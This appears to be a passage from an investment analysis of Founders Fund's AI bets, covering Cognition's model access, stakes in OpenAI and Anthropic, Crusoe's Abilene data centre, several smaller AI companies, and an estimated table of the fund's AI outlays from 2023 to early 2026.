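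A supplier can also restrict a customer's access. In June 2025, while OpenAI was trying to buy Windsurf, Windsurf revealed that Anthropic had sharply reduced its direct access to Claude. According to The American Bazaar, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and some Windsurf customers switched to rival tools. Windsurf regained access after Cognition bought it, and Windsurf's chief executive, Jeff Wang, said the company was friends with Anthropic again, VentureBeat reported.

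Anthropic seems to have objected more to Windsurf's likely owner than to its product, because Cognition also competed with Claude Code. OpenAI similarly withdrew its models from Cursor in August 2026, after SpaceX, which also develops AI models, bought the company. Cognition's access to models is therefore safer while no model company owns it, though that may change if Devin starts taking many customers from Claude Code or Codex. A sale to a model company would put that access at greater risk, which matters to investors who eventually want to sell their shares.

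Cognition also presents its independence as an advantage for customers. Its *Do it all with Devin* (2026) promises to choose and combine the best models for each job instead of tying customers to one provider. This works as long as several companies sell good models and compete on price. Cognition has also begun training its own models. By May 2026, its SWE-1.6 had become the most used model in Windsurf, where customers liked its cost and speed. That should reduce what Cognition pays its suppliers, but popularity in a code editor does not show that the model could replace the best ones for Devin's hardest tasks.

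### Room for more than one winner

Cognition does not have to beat Anthropic and OpenAI if customers will pay for several coding agents. The investment arm of the trading company Robinhood put $75 million into OpenAI in April 2026 and $10 million into Cognition that September. "It's not a winner-take-all market," said Sarah Pinto, who heads the investment arm (Chittum, 2026, *Robinhood bets $10 million on AI coding tool maker Cognition*). She pointed out that Robinhood's own engineers use several coding tools.

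Cognition's sales support her claim, though one would expect an investor with shares in both companies to make it. Its revenue almost tripled between May and December 2026, while Codex and Claude Code were both on the market. A large company may also want a supplier that is free to change models, especially after seeing what happened to Windsurf and Cursor.

Pinto's argument is less reassuring about profit. Customers who use several agents can compare prices every month and move their work to the cheapest one that is good enough, and two of Cognition's main rivals can run their own models at cost. Cognition could find room in the market and still not earn enough profit to justify $78 billion. Founders Fund is partly protected because it also owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic.

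## AI labs, data centres and smaller companies

### OpenAI and Anthropic

Founders Fund has probably owned OpenAI shares since the spring of 2023. That April, a group of venture firms bought just over $300 million of them at a valuation of $27 billion to $29 billion. TechCrunch's *OpenAI closes $300M share sale at $27B-29B valuation* cites a source who said Founders Fund was also investing. This fits Luttig's remark three months later that the firm had invested in a model provider, which he did not name.

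The deal was a tender offer, so the money went to existing shareholders who sold their shares, not to OpenAI. Reuters first reported a sum of $10 billion or more, which probably included a separate investment by Microsoft, and corrected it to $300 million in Babu's *OpenAI closes $300 million funding round at $27 billion-$29 billion valuation*. TechCrunch named five buyers besides Founders Fund. If all six firms bought equal amounts, Founders Fund paid about $50 million for just under 0.2% of OpenAI.

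The firm invested in OpenAI again in August 2025, when OpenAI raised $8.3 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. The lead investor, Dragoneer, put in $2.8 billion, according to *OpenAI’s latest funding round was so popular early investors were reportedly miffed* (Smith, 2025). Investors wanted five times as many shares as OpenAI was selling, and many early backers got fewer than they had hoped. The other 11 investors that Smith names put in at most $5.5 billion between them, an average of no more than $500 million each. The size of Founders Fund's investment is undisclosed.

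Two months later, current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after share sale*. Founders Fund's August purchase had gained two-thirds on paper. The hypothetical $50 million from 2023 would have been worth up to $900 million, depending on dilution.

Founders Fund made its first direct investment in Anthropic in February 2026, according to TechCrunch's *Founders Fund nears $6 billion close for latest growth fund, sources say*. The round raised $30 billion at a post-money valuation of $380 billion. Anthropic (2026) named two lead investors and five co-leads, including Founders Fund, but did not say how much each put in. Founders Fund reportedly invested $1.25 billion.

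That amount would have bought about 0.3% of Anthropic and used about 27% of the firm's $4.6 billion growth fund. It helps explain the fund's high average cheque, since the other six companies would have received only about $490 million each.

Founders Fund invested in Anthropic late. In March 2025, when Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $61.5 billion, $1.25 billion would have bought about 2% of the company. Founders Fund got a much smaller stake than it could have had then, but by the time it invested, Anthropic had already proved it could sell its product. Anthropic's revenue had grown more than tenfold in a year, to an annual rate of $14 billion. Founders Fund paid about 27 times revenue, compared with roughly 40 times for investors in March 2025.

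Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. A week later it was worth $1.6 trillion, counting shares that employees and others have the right to receive, according to *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026). Adjusted for the new shares sold at the listing, Founders Fund's stake would be worth at most about $4.8 billion, nearly four times what it reportedly paid. Any other shares Anthropic issued after February would lower that figure. The investment firm Iconiq made a similar return, investing more than $6 billion since 2025 for a stake worth over $26 billion, according to *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

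### Owning two rivals

Owning stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic protects an investor who can't tell which will win. If a firm puts $1 billion into each and one becomes worthless, it breaks even if the other doubles. Founders Fund's Anthropic stake has more than doubled, and the fund's paper gain of about $3.5 billion would cover the complete loss of an OpenAI investment almost three times as large as its Anthropic investment.

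Owning both doesn't help if the two companies cut prices until neither earns much, or if a third developer beats them.

TechCrunch described Founders Fund as one of the few firms with significant stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, though how few depends on what counts as significant. By 2026, large investors commonly held stakes in both. Of the 12 investors that Smith names in OpenAI's August 2025 round, eight also appear in Anthropic's list of investors six months later, including Sequoia, Coatue and Dragoneer.

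### Crusoe and the Abilene data centre

Crusoe started in 2018 by putting small data centres in containers next to American oil wells, as SiliconANGLE's *AI-focused data center startup Crusoe raises $600M at $2.8B valuation* (2024) recounts. These data centres ran on natural gas that the wells would otherwise have burned off. The company now builds large data centres near sources of cheap energy and rents out computing power through its own cloud service.

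Founders Fund led Crusoe's $600 million round in December 2024, which valued the company at $2.8 billion. Nvidia and Fidelity also took part. Founders Fund did not disclose how much it invested. Crusoe's announcement included Thiel's remark about thinking big and a quote from the partner Sean Liu, who praised Crusoe's prices and speed and said Founders Fund invests in "smart people solving difficult problems".

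Crusoe had recently announced a data centre in Abilene, Texas, with a planned capacity of more than 1.2 gigawatts, about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. The site became the first in Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data centre project. Asplund's *Unmentioned Stargate partner* explains that Crusoe would spend about $12 billion through 2026 to build and co-own the site, then lease it to Oracle. OpenAI uses the computing power and trained its Astra model there.

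The $600 million round would have paid for only a twentieth of Abilene. Crusoe could build it because the investment firm Blue Owl and the bank JPMorgan provided financing. Founders Fund invested at a valuation of about ten times Crusoe's estimated 2024 revenue of $276 million, a far lower multiple than for Cognition or Anthropic. But Crusoe has to spend much more than a software company on buildings and equipment to earn each dollar.

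Founders Fund also invested in two later Crusoe rounds that others led. Crusoe raised $1.375 billion in October 2025 at an expected valuation of more than $10 billion, according to Cooley's *Crusoe Announces $1.375 Billion Oversubscribed Series E* (2025). In September 2026 it raised $3.9 billion at a valuation of $30.9 billion, according to Dina's *Crusoe raises $3.9bn at a $30.9bn valuation* (2026). Its valuation had risen 11-fold in 21 months. After dilution from the two rounds, each $100 million that Founders Fund invested in 2024 would be worth about $830 million on paper.

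Founders Fund's holdings in Crusoe and OpenAI would probably both lose value if OpenAI needed much less computing power. Oracle's lease on the Abilene site would protect Crusoe for a while, since Oracle owes the rent whether or not OpenAI needs the site, but Crusoe would struggle to find customers for another data centre like it.

Crusoe is already preparing for a different market by building small data centres in a factory and trucking them to places with spare power. Its chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, said that running a finished model for users takes far fewer chips than training one, and that a site like Abilene can be overkill. Thiel's argument about scale is more convincing for training models than for running them, although Crusoe may build so many small sites that their combined size is still enormous.

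### Smaller infrastructure companies

The figures for the next few companies come from Wikipedia's article on Founders Fund and are less certain than those for Crusoe.

Armada makes movable data centres for factories and the military. Founders Fund led Armada's $55 million round in December 2023 and joined rounds of $40 million in 2024 and $131 million in 2025. Armada's chief executive, Dan Wright, said the idea for the company came partly from discussions with Founders Fund and other investors. Crusoe has begun trucking data centres to customers, so it may end up competing with Armada.

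Hydra Host rents out servers with graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. Trae Stephens of Founders Fund led its $8 million first round. The firm also led a $15 million round in 2025 for Prime Intellect, whose users pool their computers to train models. Both investments back computing power spread over many owners, and they are small compared with the investment in Abilene, which concentrates it in one place.

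Substrate wants to make chips by printing circuits with X-rays instead of the extreme ultraviolet light that today's most advanced factories use. In October 2025 it raised $100 million from Founders Fund, General Catalyst and others at a valuation of $1 billion. Reports in 2024 put the eventual cost of its planned Texas factory at $10 billion, about a hundred times the amount raised.

Databricks, which sells software for storing and analysing company data, is a much larger business. Founders Fund put "low hundreds of millions of dollars" into Databricks' $10 billion round in December 2024.

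### Scale AI's payout

Founders Fund led a 2019 round for Scale AI, the training data company. In June 2025, Meta planned to invest nearly $15 billion in Scale. The Information reported that the deal would bring large payouts for early investors, including Founders Fund, but did not say how much the firm would get.

Scale's investors received money, whereas the gains on OpenAI and Crusoe were only higher valuations. But Founders Fund chose Scale three years before ChatGPT appeared, so the payout reflects well on its earlier judgement and doesn't show how well it invested during the boom. The firm still benefited from the boom, since Meta might have paid far less without it.

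### Netic and Enter

Netic sells AI software that automates work for home repair companies, car businesses and healthcare providers. Founders Fund led Netic's $23 million round in November 2025 and had also led the previous round. According to Bloomberg, as cited by Wikipedia, the firm had backed only two other startups, Anduril and Cognition, three times in a row so early.

Founders Fund invested in Netic more than once, which suggests that the partners liked what they saw after the first investment. But this is weak evidence about Netic's prospects, because investors tend to support companies they already have a stake in. The amounts were also very small for a firm with billions of dollars.

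Enter makes AI software for lawyers in Brazil. Founders Fund and Sequoia co-led its first large funding round. Founders Fund had already invested in DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", in 2019 and 2020, before the current generation of language models. The Wall Street Journal overlooked those investments in September 2025 when it described Enter as the firm's only bet on legal AI.

The partners have not published an argument for investing in either company. Both roughly fit Luttig's rule about hard-to-copy products, since each deals with the details of a particular trade or legal system, but a better general model could still do much of the same work.

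### What counts as an AI investment

One useful test is whether a company would have most of its business without generative AI. OpenAI and Anthropic would not. Crusoe had customers before the boom but would be far smaller without it.

Anduril would still have most of its business if chatbots did not exist. It makes drones and other weapons that use AI to find targets and steer themselves, and armies would want these anyway. Whether to count Anduril as a generative AI investment matters a great deal because of the amount involved. Wikipedia reports that Founders Fund put $1 billion into Anduril's $2.5 billion round in 2025, its largest investment up to that time.

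General Matter, the nuclear fuel startup, also fails the test, although The Information reported that Founders Fund presented it as an AI bet. Investors were keen on AI, so the firm had an obvious reason to describe a fuel company that way. The size of Founders Fund's investment is undisclosed, so including General Matter would raise the total by an unknown amount.

Databricks is the hardest company to classify. Customers used its software before ChatGPT, but they also use it to prepare data for AI and to build applications. Including it is reasonable, and at a few hundred million dollars it changes the total much less than Anduril does.

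### Adding up the cheques

The amount is public for only three of these investments: $1.25 billion in Anthropic, $1 billion in Anduril and the low hundreds of millions in Databricks. The Anthropic investment dates from 2026, so the only known amounts for 2023 to 2025 are for Anduril and Databricks, the two companies whose place on the list is most doubtful.

Adding up the funding rounds overstates how much Founders Fund invested, because the totals include other investors' money. The rounds it joined at OpenAI, Crusoe and the smaller companies between 2023 and 2025, plus the three it led at Cognition, come to about $11.5 billion, but the firm had at most about $8.9 billion in its funds for companies of every kind. Databricks would add $10 billion, of which Founders Fund supplied only about 2%, and Anthropic would add another $30 billion, of which it supplied about 4%.

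The table gives a rough estimate of what Founders Fund itself invested from 2023 to February 2026. Apart from the three public figures, the ranges are guesses based on the size of each round and the firm's role in it.

| Holding | Estimated outlay | Running total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.25 billion | $1.25 billion | Reported cheque |
| OpenAI | $0.3–1.0 billion | $1.6–2.3 billion | Average of at most $500 million for other investors in August 2025, with room for more |
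| Crusoe | $0.2–0.6 billion | $1.8–2.9 billion | Led one round, joined another |
| Cognition | $0.2–0.6 billion | $2.0–3.5 billion | Led three rounds totalling about $600 million |
| Armada, Hydra Host, Prime Intellect, Substrate, Netic and Enter | $0.1–0.3 billion | $2.1–3.8 billion | Known rounds total about $370 million |
| Databricks, if included | $0.1–0.3 billion | $2.2–4.1 billion | "Low hundreds of millions" |
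| Anduril, if included | $1.0 billion | $3.2–5.1 billion | Reported cheque in 2025 |
| General Matter, if included | unknown | higher | No public figure |

Excluding the three doubtful companies, Founders Fund put roughly $2.1 billion to $3.8 billion into AI, or between a quarter and two-fifths of the $8.9 billion. Anthropic accounts for at least a third of the AI total. By the end of 2025, before the Anthropic investment, that total was $0.8 billion to $2.5 billion. Hornstein's figures imply that the firm had put about $2 billion into Anduril by then, so it may well have invested more in that one defence company than in all its new AI companies.
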